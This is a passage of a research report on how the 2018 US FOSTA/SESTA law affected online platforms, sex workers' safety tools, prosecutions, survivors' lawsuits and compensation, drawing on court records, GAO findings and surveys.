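On 21 March 2018, the day of the Senate vote, Reddit banned users from arranging "paid services involving physical sexual contact". The next day it banned r/escorts. It also removed r/MaleEscorts, r/Hookers and r/SugarDaddy. The new rule also banned trade in firearms, alcohol, tobacco, other drugs, stolen goods, personal information and forged documents, among other things (NPR 2018). The BBC's article *Reddit* describes one user's list of 38 banned communities, 12 of which concerned firearms. Reddit said publicly that it was prohibiting transactions that were "either illicit or strictly controlled" (Keck 2018, *Reddit Bans Communities From Trading Drugs, Firearms, and Paid Sex Services*).

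There is good evidence that FOSTA explains the ban on r/escorts, though it cannot explain a ban on beer trading. In *Declaration of Dr. Jessica P. Ashooh*, Ashooh (2020) swore that the law "was a factor" in the new rule and that Reddit banned the forum because of "the potential risk of liability". She was Reddit's director of policy and had primary responsibility for its content rules in 2018. The forum had about 8,000 subscribers and focused on education, safety and health. Its volunteer moderators already prohibited advertisements, links to sex workers' websites and requests for help in finding a sex worker, yet the notice that replaced the forum cited the policy against prohibited transactions (quoted in Reason, 2018).

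Her account also shows how a knowledge standard can lead to overblocking. Reddit normally warned the moderators of a borderline forum and worked with them to fix it. After FOSTA, it feared that a court would interpret such contact as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" prostitution, a phrase from the law's definition of taking part in a trafficking venture. Reddit therefore banned some forums without warning, skipping a step that might have separated lawful discussion from unlawful solicitation. But it warned r/sexworkers, a forum for questions and shared resources, instead of banning it immediately.

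The U.S. government disputed that FOSTA had caused any of this. Its lawyers argued that if r/escorts did not allow solicitation, the law did not apply to the forum and the ban "does not appear to be attributable to FOSTA". They may have read the statute correctly, but their argument about cause is weak, because overblocking always goes beyond what the law requires and by their reasoning no law could ever cause it. They made a stronger point when they noted that "a factor" need not mean the only one. They also had no opportunity to cross-examine the witnesses, and Ashooh gave her statement in support of the law's challengers.

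Facebook is a much weaker case. Its sexual solicitation rule took effect on 15 October 2018, but users only began to notice it in December, according to the magazine Out (2018). The rule banned asking for sex or nude images, even when no money was involved. It also banned "implicit" solicitation, which meant mentioning a sexual act together with something suggestive, such as sexual slang or the phrase "looking for a good time tonight".

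Brown (2018), in *Facebook Also Becoming a Sexuality-Free Zone*, reprints Facebook's explanation for its new rule on sexual solicitation. The company said its content reviewers had complained that the old policy did not adequately distinguish exploitation, such as posting an ex-partner's photographs to shame her, from solicitation, such as inviting swingers to a bar. Facebook had already banned sexual solicitation under other headings. In *We can no longer talk about sex on Facebook in Europe*, EDRi complained that the new rule also applied in Europe.

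The law may still have played a part. Techdirt's *After Getting FOSTA Turned Into Law, Facebook Tells Its Users To Stop* (2018) notes that Facebook had supported the bill and had already been sued under it by December. But EFF, which was challenging the law in court, wrote that it did not know whether FOSTA had caused the change. The National Center for Transgender Equality's *Online Censorship Is Making Sex Work More Dangerous* (2018), however, described the new policies at Facebook and Tumblr as "apparently in direct response" to the law.

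The wording especially alarmed LGBTQ users. One passage listed "sexual partner preference" among the hints that could count as solicitation, and INTO quoted a user who concluded that the rules now banned stating one's orientation. Facebook also refused advertisements for sex education. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2020) stated that the company repeatedly rejected its advertisements for a 2020 conference attended by educators, therapists and medical professionals, although it had accepted similar ones before FOSTA. These rejections are evidence that Facebook blocked lawful health information, but because they came two years after the law, they are only weak evidence that FOSTA was the cause.

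### Tumblr's ban and its filter

The dates suggest that Tumblr's ban on adult content had a cause other than FOSTA, though commentators often cite it as a result of the law. Sources disagree about whether Apple removed Tumblr from its app store before or after the ban. Majic, Ditmore and Li (2024), in *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong*, write that the removal came soon after the ban. SiliconANGLE (2018) puts Apple's decision first, on 20 November, while Pilipets and Paasonen (2022), in *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure*, write that Tumblr announced the ban in November.

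MacRumors (2018) reported on 20 November that the Tumblr app had disappeared from Apple's App Store on Friday, 16 November. Meyer (2018) reported the same day that Apple had removed it because users had been able to upload images of child sexual abuse. Tumblr announced its ban on adult content, effective 17 December, on 3 December, 17 days after the app disappeared. The app had still not returned when Stampler (2018) reported on the ban.

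Tumblr did not name FOSTA or Apple as the cause of its ban on adult content. 9to5Mac's *Tumblr set to remove all adult content from platform* quotes its chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, as writing that the company had been considering its future "over the past several months". This is the only sign of planning before Apple removed Tumblr's app, and it is vague. Verizon had acquired Tumblr in 2017 when it bought Yahoo. Fortune (2019) describes a strategy of using Verizon's media sites to sell targeted advertising, which is difficult to place beside pornography. Alexander Cho, a researcher who studied Tumblr's LGBTQ users, told Catapult's *The Weird, the Nerdy, the Horny* that he had suddenly begun to see advertisements from large companies on the site. He regarded Apple's removal of the app as the last straw.

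Techdirt's *Tumblr's New 'No Sex' Rules Show The Problems Of FOSTA* suggests that criminal liability under the law made managers at Verizon, then Tumblr's owner, even less willing to tolerate the trouble of hosting adult content. That is plausible, but nobody has produced a company document or statement to support it. Apple's removal of the Tumblr app from its App Store and the company's advertising business are enough to explain the ban on adult content without FOSTA.

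Tumblr shows how a broad ban enforced by software can flag harmless posts. Its written policy allowed nudity in art, images of breastfeeding and gender confirmation surgery, and written erotica, but its filter was far less precise. EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* reports that the filter flagged design patent drawings posted by Sarah Burstein, a law professor. They showed a boot scrubber, a tyre, a coat hanger and a pair of troll socks, and nearly all were black-and-white line drawings.

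New York City's Commission on Human Rights investigated Tumblr's porn ban and claimed that it had disproportionately affected LGBTQ users. In a 2022 settlement, described in Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*, Tumblr agreed to check about 3,000 successful appeals for signs of bias. Tumblr had reversed those decisions, so it had made at least that many mistakes. The count excludes users who left instead of appealing, and nobody can calculate an error rate without the number of posts flagged.

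Some of this overblocking is older than FOSTA. PhoneArena's *Tumblr rolls out post filter that accidentally hides LGBTQ+ content, apologizes* explains that Tumblr's earlier Safe Mode filter hid every post on blogs whose owners had marked them as adult, including many harmless LGBTQ posts. Fight for the Future (2025), which campaigns against the law, also acknowledges that services often filtered non-explicit LGBTQ material before 2018.

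### Warning lists and screening tools

Sex workers used several online tools to check clients and warn each other about violent ones. These tools are the clearest case of lawful and useful material lost in 2018, because they did not have to advertise anything. VerifyHim, which called itself "the biggest dating blacklist database on earth", announced in March 2018 that it was changing direction. The statement D'Adamo quotes does not mention the law, so only the timing links the change to it.

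Thousands of sex workers left the large platforms for a new social network, Switter, partly to vet clients. They still depended on other companies, including Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack and speeds up their delivery. Cloudflare stopped serving Switter a week after the president signed FOSTA, as Vice reported in *Cloudflare Just Banned a Social Media Refuge for Thousands of Sex Workers*.

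The Sex Workers Outreach Project USA, a support network, had planned to buy an app that would let sex workers report violence, search earlier reports and receive alerts about nearby incidents, but the app never launched. Jesse Maley, who helped lead the effort, stated in the lawsuit that the group abandoned the purchase because of FOSTA. The government disputed this, arguing that it had not been able to question her. If she is right, the law prevented a service that would not appear in any list of closures, and there may be others like it.

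### What written rules can and cannot show

Davisson and Alati (2024), in *Difficult to Just Exist*, qualitatively analyzed the community guidelines of Twitter, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat and Tumblr, focusing on nudity, sexual content and solicitation. They concluded that the restrictions have serious consequences for sex workers' ability to work safely, speak for themselves and find support, and that the platforms need more nuanced rules.

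A close reading of this kind can show how far a rule extends and what it exempts, but not how often a company enforces it. The text of Facebook's solicitation rule shows, for example, that it covered people who were not selling anything. Facebook and EFF also disagreed about enforcement, and the text cannot be used to check either side's claim. A Facebook representative suggested in 2018 that people in private groups had little to fear because the company relied on user reports. EFF replied that hostile users would infiltrate the groups and report them.

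The text of a policy also doesn't show how accurately a company applies its exceptions. Anyone who read only Tumblr's policy would have expected Burstein's patent drawings to stay up. In July 2018, YouTube removed film-maker Erika Lust's channel after she posted non-explicit interviews with sex workers, according to *How FOSTA/SESTA Will Change the Future of Indie and Feminist Porn* (Garland, 2018). YouTube cited a violation of its community guidelines.

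Written rules are even weaker evidence that the law caused a change. A company may put an old prohibition under a new heading, as Facebook did, and it can tighten enforcement without changing its rules. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need dated versions of the rules from before and after it, removal figures, and a comparison with services the law did not affect.

### Payment companies and app stores

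Many restrictions on sexual material come from companies that don't host it. *FOSTA, Explicit Content Bans, and Free Speech* places the 2018 closures in a longer history of limits set by payment processors and Apple's app store. Survivors Against SESTA's *Platforms which Discriminate Against Sex Workers* collects the terms of PayPal, Square and Stripe, all of which exclude some or all sexual products and services. Stripe's terms list pornography, which is generally lawful for adults in the United States, alongside prostitution.

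People who lose a payment account can also lose the money in it. Majic and colleagues surveyed 440 US sex workers, and Reason (2024) quotes their finding that almost 60% of respondents could not recover their money from platforms. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, found that 63% of its sample had lost access to a bank or payment service. Neither figure shows how much of the loss was due to FOSTA.

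Payment companies' influence became more visible after 2020. In December 2020 Pornhub announced that it would remove all unverified videos, and Visa and Mastercard cut ties with it shortly afterwards. EFF (2021) reports that Mastercard then began to require adult sites to document the consent and verify the identity of every performer. It also reports that Pornhub's parent company closed another of its sites, Xtube, which faced the same demands, and that AVN, an adult media company, announced that performers could no longer sell videos on its platforms because of pressure from banks. EFF traces the pressure on Pornhub to a campaign by an evangelical group, Exodus Cry, rather than to a statute. But a payment company earns only a small fee from each sale, so it has as little stake in the material as the message board in Wu's theory, and even less ability to examine it.

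The influence of app stores is easier to isolate, because the same service often runs on several kinds of device. In 2021 the chat service Discord blocked access to adult servers on Apple's mobile devices but not on Android phones or desktop computers. Only Apple's rules plausibly explain that difference. Tumblr also blocked tags from search results in its Apple app that year. Quartz reported that a user had found at least 446 blocked tags, including "girl", "sad" and "me". In *Tumblr vs. the App Store*, Tsai quotes a former Tumblr engineer who estimated that Apple's reviewers found pornography in about one in every five updates Tumblr submitted. Tumblr apparently found it easier to block hundreds of ordinary words than to satisfy the reviewers case by case.

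### Rules since relaxed

Some platforms have partly reversed their restrictions. In autumn 2022 Tumblr allowed nudity again if users labelled it, but kept its ban on images of explicit sexual acts, as Dazed reported. Matt Mullenweg, chief executive of Tumblr's owner, Automattic, said he agreed in principle with the old, more permissive policy but could not restore it. He named payment companies and app stores among the obstacles, according to the Independent's *Tumblr boss says the internet has fundamentally changed its stance on pornography*. Mullenweg also wrote, in a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Censorship and the porn tech stack*, that a new adult social network would have to stay out of Apple's app store and take payment in cryptocurrency.

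OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual material, announced a ban on explicit content in August 2021 but withdrew it a week later after protests. The ban would have removed much of what its customers paid for. Services that earn less from such material have had less reason to reverse their restrictions. Reddit tightened its rules further in April 2019, when it stopped accepting advertisements for adult products (Hall, 2019, *Reddit Bans Ads For 'Adult-Oriented Products and Services'*).

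Facebook's parent company, Meta, has kept its solicitation rule but narrowed it. By May 2026 the rule expressly allowed users to promote sex education, discuss sexual practices and express a desire for sex. A suggestive post now counts as implicit solicitation only if it also gives contact details or invites people to get in touch, a condition the 2018 rule did not contain. Meta made these changes while FOSTA remained in force, which suggests that the law never required the broader version.

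## Prosecutions, lawsuits and the official record

FOSTA required GAO to report to Congress on the restitution and damages victims had obtained under the new offence. GAO published its findings in June 2021. By March 2021, federal prosecutors had charged one person with the aggravated form of the offence and had not sought restitution, and no court had awarded damages.

### Eleven federal cases

The Justice Department's databases cannot be searched for cases against website operators, so GAO assembled its own list. It began with a partial list from the department's Criminal Division and searched press releases. The department also emailed all 94 U.S. Attorneys' offices, and two suggested four more possible cases. GAO left out sites on the dark web and sites that mainly carried pornography. It found 11 cases from 2014 through 2020 and treated that number as a minimum.

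| Site | Filed | Main charges |
|---|---|---|
| MyRedBook | June 2014 | Travel Act, money laundering |
| Rentboy | August 2015 | Travel Act, money laundering |
| Backpage (three cases) | March and April 2018 | Travel Act, money laundering |
| Flawless Escorts | July 2018 | Money laundering |
| Supermatchescort | November 2018 | Travel Act |
| WeHaveFunTimes | March 2019 | Travel Act, child sex trafficking |
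| IndependentGirls | May 2019 | Travel Act, sex trafficking |
| VIPescorts | February 2020 | Money laundering |
| CityXGuide | June 2020 | FOSTA's new crime, Travel Act, money laundering |

Prosecutors filed six of these cases after FOSTA took effect, but by GAO's count they charged the aggravated form of the new crime only against CityXGuide. That count excludes the basic offence, which prosecutors had charged a year before the CityXGuide case in an Oklahoma case, *United States v. Palms*. The judge acquitted the defendant on that charge without sending it to the jury.

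Justice Department officials gave GAO two reasons for charging the new crime so rarely. The Constitution bars punishment for acts committed before a criminal law existed, so the crime covered only conduct from 11 April 2018 onward. Prosecutors were also already winning cases under the Travel Act and money-laundering statutes. The first reason matters less each year, but the second still applies. Officials did see some use for the new crime, because its 25-year maximum exceeds the usual 5, 10 or 20 years under the older laws, and an extra charge improves the chance of a conviction.

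The absence of restitution as of March 2021 is weak evidence about the law. FOSTA requires restitution when an operator recklessly disregarded trafficking, but only after a conviction, and the CityXGuide case was still pending. The only civil claim GAO found is also weak evidence. The plaintiff sought $26 million under several laws and the Constitution, and the court dismissed the case partly because judges are immune from such suits. The Human Trafficking Institute, a research and training group, suggested to GAO that victims might not want to relive their abuse years later, or might lack the money to gather evidence.

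### Harder investigations

Evidence against traffickers became harder to obtain after April 2018. GAO cites a 2019 FBI document, according to which the bureau's ability to identify and locate victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly since the seizure of Backpage. Investigators knew the site well, and it generally responded to legal requests for information. (Its cooperation had limits, since its staff had also deleted incriminating words from advertisements.)

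Many of the remaining sites moved their servers, hosting and domain registrations to countries where prostitution is legal, mostly in Europe. Getting evidence through a foreign government can take months or years. Some sites took payment in cryptocurrency or shop gift cards, which are harder to trace than bank cards. Sellers also used social media and messaging apps more, where encryption, false names and disappearing messages hinder investigators.

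The FBI linked its difficulties to the seizure, and GAO concluded that the wider market changes could not be attributed to the seizure or FOSTA alone. It is therefore unknown how much FOSTA contributed to these problems.

### CityXGuide

Wilhan Martono registered the domain names of several advertising sites on 8 April 2018, two days after the seizure of Backpage and three days before the president signed FOSTA. According to *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2022), advertisers on Martono's sites chose from a ready-made list of "intimate activities" and could pay for better placement. Police and federal agents repeatedly emailed him to warn that traffickers were using the sites, but he kept the sites running. Prosecutors estimated that he made more than $21 million.

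Only one of the 28 counts against Martono fell under FOSTA, according to the charges listed by ICE, the federal immigration and customs agency. In August 2021 he pleaded guilty to that count, the first guilty plea under FOSTA, and to a conspiracy charge based on the Travel Act. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $15 million. Before the sentencing, the Department of Justice had asked victims to describe their injuries so that prosecutors could request compensation, but the U.S. Attorney's Office mentioned no restitution when it announced the sentence.

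Martono's conduct was so clearly illegal that his conviction gave other sites, such as dating sites and health forums, little guidance on how much contact with sex workers the law allowed.

### The constitutional challenge

Five plaintiffs sued in June 2018 to have FOSTA struck down. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation had censored its own information about sex work. Human Rights Watch feared that documenting abuses against sex workers might now be a crime, and the Internet Archive feared prosecution over old web pages it had preserved. Alex Andrews ran Rate That Rescue, a site where sex workers warned each other about violence and shared information about services. She sat on the board of the group that had abandoned its plan for a safety app. Koszyk, the massage therapist, had lost his Craigslist advertisements.

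The trial court dismissed the case in September 2018, finding that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning an actual or threatened injury that a court could remedy. The appeals court revived it in January 2020, holding that the new crime arguably covered Andrews's site and that Koszyk could trace the loss of his advertisements to FOSTA. The holding on Koszyk supports the view that the law caused Craigslist's closures, although standing requires less proof than a finding of fact at trial.

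The trial court then upheld the law in 2022, and the plaintiffs appealed again. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States*, Judge Millett (2023) explained why the appeals court read "promote or facilitate" narrowly. In criminal law, promoting prostitution has long meant recruiting a prostitute or finding premises or customers. Two weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had treated "facilitation" as another name for aiding and abetting. The statute also refers to the prostitution "of another person", which Millett took to mean helping to bring about a particular person's prostitution, not making sex work easier in general. When a law has two plausible readings, courts also prefer the one that avoids a constitutional problem.

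On this reading, the crime does not cover general advocacy, general advice that protects sex workers from abuse, or the preservation of old web pages. That resolved most of the fears of Woodhull, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Archive. Andrews got less reassurance, because in 2020 the same court had thought that her site's information about payment processors might be illegal even on the narrow reading, and Millett did not include it among the protected activities. Koszyk gained nothing, because he needed Craigslist to reopen a section and the ruling did not require that.

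The ruling also does not bind state courts or federal courts elsewhere. In Techdirt's *DC Circuit Says FOSTA Is Perfectly Constitutional, Nothing To See Here*, a critic of the law called the narrow reading "great in theory" but wrote that many companies still refused to host such speech because they wanted to avoid lawsuits.

### Survivors' suits against websites

FOSTA had left unclear whether survivors suing a website must prove that it knew of the trafficking, or only that it should have known.

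The Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, settled the question for its region in *Doe v. Reddit*. The plaintiffs sued Reddit because its users had posted and circulated sexual images of children. The court held that FOSTA's exception depends on the website's own conduct, not its users'. A plaintiff must show that the site actually knew of the trafficking, actively furthered it and benefited as a result. Ignoring the trafficking is not enough. The plaintiffs lost because their allegations did not meet this standard.

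A later case shows how hard this test is to meet. A trafficker coerced two 13-year-old boys into making sexual images of themselves, which later spread on Twitter. One boy and his mother reported the material and proved his age. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the material and found no violation. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit accepted that this review showed Twitter knew what the videos were, but held that failing to remove them was not an active step in trafficking. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2026.

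The boys' lawyers work for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group that had supported FOSTA. NCOSE's *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In* explains that two claims can continue. Neither claim relies on FOSTA. One alleges that Twitter failed to report the material to the national clearinghouse for child abuse reports, and the other that its reporting tools were obstructive.

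In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied the test in *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* to a company that shared advertising revenue with uploaders. A woman whose childhood abuse appeared in videos on the company's pornography sites alleged that she had asked it to remove them since at least 2017. Two of the three judges ruled against her, partly because she had not alleged that she told the company about the trafficking before her lawyer wrote to it in 2020, after which it removed the videos. Judge Sidney Fitzwater dissented, citing her allegations that the company reviewed videos before publication and kept sharing profits with the channel after taking hers down. In his view, paying the uploader was active participation. The decision sets no precedent, but the disagreement shows that judges can still apply the test differently to the same facts.

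An Alabama suit against Pornhub has gone further. According to Goldman (2025), *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM*, a judge let a class of plaintiffs proceed and refused to rule for the company before trial. A new judge denied Pornhub an immediate appeal in May 2025.

*Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, by the campaign group NCOSE, calls the law "almost useless for survivors". It blames wording that technology companies had sought, and points out that a survivor suing a hotel need only show that the hotel should have known about the trafficking. Reason, which opposes the law, complains that FOSTA helped plaintiffs bring trafficking suits over an ever wider range of conduct. Both complaints can be true, because defendants spend money even on suits they win.

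The western courts have ruled that a website does not become liable for trafficking merely by leaving up a post, even one it has reviewed, so deleting lawful posts about sex work gives it little extra protection against these claims there. But companies did not have that ruling in 2018, when Craigslist closed its personals; it came four and a half years later.

### The software supplier

Campaigners cite as their success the suit against Salesforce, which sold Backpage software for managing its customers. A girl known in court as G.G. ran away from home at 13, and a trafficker advertised her on Backpage. She and her mother sued Salesforce in March 2020. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, revived it in 2023. According to Justia's *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2023), the court relied on allegations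 that Salesforce had given Backpage business advice and custom-tailored software. It held that the venture did not have to be mainly a trafficking business and that Salesforce did not have to know about G.G. in particular.

Plaintiffs therefore face an easier test against Salesforce than they did against Reddit, although Salesforce was further from the harm. Section 230 protects a website that hosts the offending post unless FOSTA's exception applies, and that exception requires criminal conduct. The Seventh Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Salesforce, regardless of the exception, so G.G. could rely on the ordinary "should have known" standard, which Congress had added to the civil statute in 2008. The case is therefore doubtful evidence that FOSTA itself helped survivors.

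In January 2026, after the case returned to the trial court, a judge refused to dismiss it. *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the judge distinguished occasional technical support, which would not count as participation, from five years of helping Backpage adapt the software to its needs. Goldman worries that suppliers will now have to judge, with little information, whether their customers' businesses are legal. When Salesforce worked for Backpage, courts had consistently held that the site was not liable for its users' advertisements. The cheapest response for a supplier is to turn away any customer connected with sex, lawful or not. A supplier could also offer only standard products and learn as little as possible about how customers use them.

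G.G. has not yet had a trial. In March 2026 the judge paused the Illinois litigation until the criminal case against Backpage's founder and former executives ends (Kim 2026, *Salesforce Wins Stay Of Backpage Trafficking Cases In Illinois*). A Texas judge had paused similar suits in October 2025.

### What survivors received

Survivors' best prospect of payment has come from the Backpage prosecution. In December 2024, the Department of Justice obtained more than $200 million in assets traceable to Backpage's profits, and the following July it opened a compensation scheme. People whose traffickers advertised them on the site between 2004 and its seizure could claim for financial losses. Survivors advertised on CityXGuide could also apply, according to *Backpage and CityXGuide Trafficking Survivors* (2025), a notice from the US child-protection charity NCMEC. The law firm Milbank (2026), which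 helped survivors apply for free, reports that the department received more than 10,000 petitions by the time the scheme closed in March 2026.

The Backpage convictions were for money laundering and conspiring to promote unlawful commercial sex, under laws that existed before FOSTA. The compensation scheme is therefore strong evidence that prosecuting an operator and seizing its profits can raise money for victims, but much weaker evidence for making websites easier to sue.

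### A large reaction to a rarely used law

Prosecutors seldom charged the new crime and survivors rarely won in court, yet companies closed forums, advertising sections and safety tools. Prosecutions may have been rare because the law deterred operators from breaking it. GAO's evidence partly supports this explanation, because many operators of commercial sex sites closed, suspended their American business or moved abroad. But the law did not deter every operator. In November 2020, GAO's investigator visited 27 sites still serving the American market, and 18 openly promoted in-person sexual services. Martono entered the market after Congress had passed the law. Deterrence also cannot justify the loss of Koszyk's massage advertisements or Reddit's discussion forum, since Congress had not set out to stop either.

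Vague wording explains those losses better. Pounced.org's volunteers wrote that they could not tell what counted as facilitating prostitution, and judges disagreed about it for five years. But if vagueness were the only cause, services should have returned after the 2023 ruling. Meta's narrower solicitation rule is consistent with a recovery, but the company has not linked it to the ruling. A closed service may also lack the staff or users it needs to reopen.

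Severe penalties can make even a remote risk expensive. Suppose a site's lawyers think there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a federal case that would cost the company $100 million, including lost business. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, which could easily exceed what a free personals section earns. The owners may also fear prison, a risk the company cannot take on for them. But money laundering already carried up to 20 years, so the length of the new sentences cannot fully explain how sites responded. FOSTA also let state prosecutors and private plaintiffs bring cases.

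Private suits are expensive even for companies that win. Salesforce earned about $1.4 million from Backpage and has been defending G.G.'s case for more than six years. Delayed appeals may now add to websites' costs. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) criticises an August 2026 decision that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. These costs help explain why companies remain cautious, but in March 2018 companies could only have predicted them, because survivors had not yet brought the suits.

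The count of FOSTA charges also understates the danger that operators saw. Federal prosecutors brought at least nine cases against site operators from March 2018 to the end of 2020, and the Backpage indictment alone named seven people. An executive deciding whether to keep an escort forum open would hardly have cared which statute the next indictment cited. These prosecutions cannot explain Craigslist's decision, because it acted two weeks before the Backpage seizure. The most convincing explanation for Craigslist and Pounced.org, and the one the decision rule predicts, is that an unclear law with a frightening maximum penalty applied to services that earned little or nothing.

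Official records are a poor guide to overblocking because Congress told GAO to count civil suits and restitution orders but never asked anyone to count the lawful posts removed or safety tools abandoned. GAO counted only federal prosecutions, so its total excludes state cases. Court files rarely contain a company's legal advice, its confidential settlements, or the threatening letters that led it to close a forum. Sex workers who lost a way to check clients appear in these records only if they joined a lawsuit or gave evidence in one.

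## Surveys and interviews with sex workers and trafficking survivors

Sex workers' organisations began surveying their own communities within days of FOSTA's signing, and academic researchers followed with long interviews and a larger survey. Most respondents reported losing income, and many said their work had become more dangerous. These studies explain well how losing a website can lead to harm, but they provide much weaker evidence of how common the harm was and how much of it the law caused.

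### Four surveys

COYOTE RI (Call Off Your Old Tired Ethics Rhode Island) is a group of current and former sex workers, trafficking survivors and allies. It opened an online survey on 14 April 2018, three days after the president signed FOSTA and eight days after the seizure of Backpage, and shared it on social media and through other sex workers' organisations. *COYOTE-RI Impact Survey Results* (2018) reports 262 responses by 25 May, although some of the counts add up to 269. The share of respondents who screened clients, by checking their identity or reputation before meeting, fell from 92% before the law to 63% afterwards. Sixty per cent said they had taken on less safe clients to make ends meet.

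*Surviving SESTA* (Brown and Robinson, 2019) analysed the same survey after it had been open for a year. By then the survey had 279 responses, only 17 more than the May total, so the paper's findings mostly describe the first six weeks.

In 2019, Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and allies, ran a month-long online survey, sharing the link on Twitter and through DecrimNY, a New York coalition for decriminalising sex work. Blunt and Wolf report in *Erased* that 72.5% of the 98 respondents faced more economic instability after April 2018 and that 81% had difficulty advertising. The collective then interviewed 38 mainly street-based sex workers through a mutual-aid group in western Massachusetts. (Blunt and Wolf also give this number as 36 and 41.) Few of them had steady access to a phone, most did not know what FOSTA was, and only 19% reported more economic instability.

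COYOTE RI ran a second survey in July and August 2022. It posted the link on social media and sent it to escorts who advertised online. Men were slow to respond, so it offered them $10 in the last few days. Only people who had worked both before and after FOSTA could take part. Of the 332 who started, 227 finished. The questions covered violence, income, housing, screening and dealings with the police. 82% of respondents said their income had fallen.

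Majic and colleagues took the most care to verify who was answering. They wrote their 2023 survey with sex workers and community groups, distributed it through those partners' networks and paid $20 for each eligible response. The first round quickly drew 2,850 responses, many of them fraudulent. The researchers checked locations and internet addresses, looked for inconsistent answers, then recruited again with single-use links. They ended with 440 responses they considered valid. Of these respondents, 78% had lost access to a platform at some point. Majic and colleagues write that 88% of those then lost income, though their breakdown implies about 84%. Almost a third of those who answered a follow-up question said their income had never recovered.

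Only 52 of the survey's 440 respondents said whether a payment company had kept their money when it closed their account, and 36 said it had. Of those 36, 14 got the money back, 15 did not and 7 were still trying. The widely quoted "almost 60%" who could not recover their money combines the last two groups, which make up 22 of the 36 people.

| | 2018 | 2019 (online group) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
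| Respondents | 262 | 98 | 227 finished | 440 |
| Money | 70% saw their income change after Backpage closed | 72.5% less stable | 82% lost income | 84–88% of those who lost a platform lost income |
| Screening | Fell from 92% to 63% | 21% lost online safety tools | 78% could not screen as they wished | 22.5% lost screening tools |
| Started or returned to street work | No figure | No figure | 11% | 12% |
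| Pimps | No figure | No figure | 55% or 45% saw more recruitment | 9% approached after losing a platform |

(The 2023 figures for screening and street work cover the 302 people who knew about FOSTA and said how they had responded to it.)

The last two surveys had similar results on street work but very different results on screening and pimps. This is partly because the 2022 survey recruited escorts, while 70% of the 2023 respondents had worked by webcam, phone or video and only 35% had ever been independent escorts. A webcam performer does not need to check whether a client would be violent in person. Respondents were also asked different questions. Those in 2022 were asked about any increase in recruitment by pimps, and those in 2023 were asked what had followed the loss of a platform. COYOTE RI's own figure is also doubtful, because it is 55% in the table and 45% in the text, with no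 explanation.

### From a lost website to harm

The harm respondents describe usually starts with financial problems. An advertisement on Backpage cost between $2 and $21, and 40% of the online group in Blunt and Wolf's study had found more than half of their clients there. Afterwards, 46% could not afford to advertise. One respondent to the 2022 survey wrote that advertising on a single site could cost $800 a month in a large city, and that attracting clients usually took at least three sites.

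People who need money are less able to refuse a client or a request. In 2022, 35% said they had lowered their rates and 41% said they had begun offering services they were uncomfortable with. Brown and Robinson quote one person who no longer screened anyone because, she wrote, "I don't have the privilege to choose."

Screening also became harder for sex workers who still wanted to do it. They commonly ask a new client to write from a work email address, look him up in court records, or ask another sex worker for a reference. These checks require trust, and after FOSTA clients were more afraid of the police and less willing to identify themselves. Some sex workers stopped giving references because they thought a reference might count as promoting prostitution. Warning lists of dangerous clients also closed. In the 2022 survey, 68% said they had used at least two such lists before the law,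 39% immediately after it and 43% by the time of the survey. The replacement lists lacked years of old reports, so, one respondent said, "a lot of predators got a fresh slate."

Sex workers who can't find or check clients alone may turn to someone who offers to do it for them. The clearest example comes from *Anti-Trafficking in the Time of FOSTA/SESTA* (Musto, Fehrenbacher and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 58 sex workers and trafficked people in New York and Los Angeles. They were recruited through workplaces, community organisations, special courts for trafficking cases and word of mouth. Most were migrants, and about half were transgender. Lily, a 53-year-old woman from Asia, had worked under a hotel boss until she began advertising for herself on Backpage. When the site closed, she lost her clients and ran out of money. She went to work in a massage parlour that took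 walk-in customers. She could not go out, and said she "felt like I was in prison again."

The same links may explain some of the effects abroad. In New Zealand, where sex work is legal, an outreach worker told Musto and colleagues that many people came to her organisation for help on the day a local advertising site, Crackr, went offline along with Backpage. One had just found a flat after being homeless and feared losing it.

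Each step in this chain is plausible, but no survey followed the same people from one step to the next. COYOTE RI could have checked whether the respondents who lost their warning lists also reported more violence, but it published only separate totals. Worse screening also doesn't necessarily mean more violence overall. If a person sees half as many clients and the risk at each meeting rises by 50%, her total risk falls by a quarter. The finding that 39% reported more client violence in 2022 is therefore more important evidence than the figures on screening.

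Some people saw little change or did better. Musto and colleagues found that a minority of established sex workers gained, because regular clients who could no longer look for new people online came back to them. One respondent to the 2022 survey left a brothel after its business collapsed and was happier and more prosperous working alone. The street-based group in Massachusetts shared its warning lists mostly on paper and by word of mouth, and FOSTA did not affect the lists.

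### Trafficking survivors

The 2022 survey is the only one of the four with separate results for trafficking survivors on most questions. It divided them into two overlapping groups, those who had experienced force, fraud or coercion within the sex industry and those who had entered it as minors. Both groups count as trafficking survivors under federal law, but COYOTE RI notes that most of these people would not call themselves that.

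| Reported after FOSTA | All respondents | Survivors of force, fraud or coercion (about 50) | Entered as minors (about 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More force or coercion | 40% | 64% | 56% |
| More fraud | 37% | 58% | 48% |
| More violence from clients | 39% | 67% | 52% |
| More pressure to provide unwanted services | 54% | 66% | 68% |
| Turned to street work | 11% | 17% | 24% |
| Less likely to report an assault to police | 70% | 63% | 78% |

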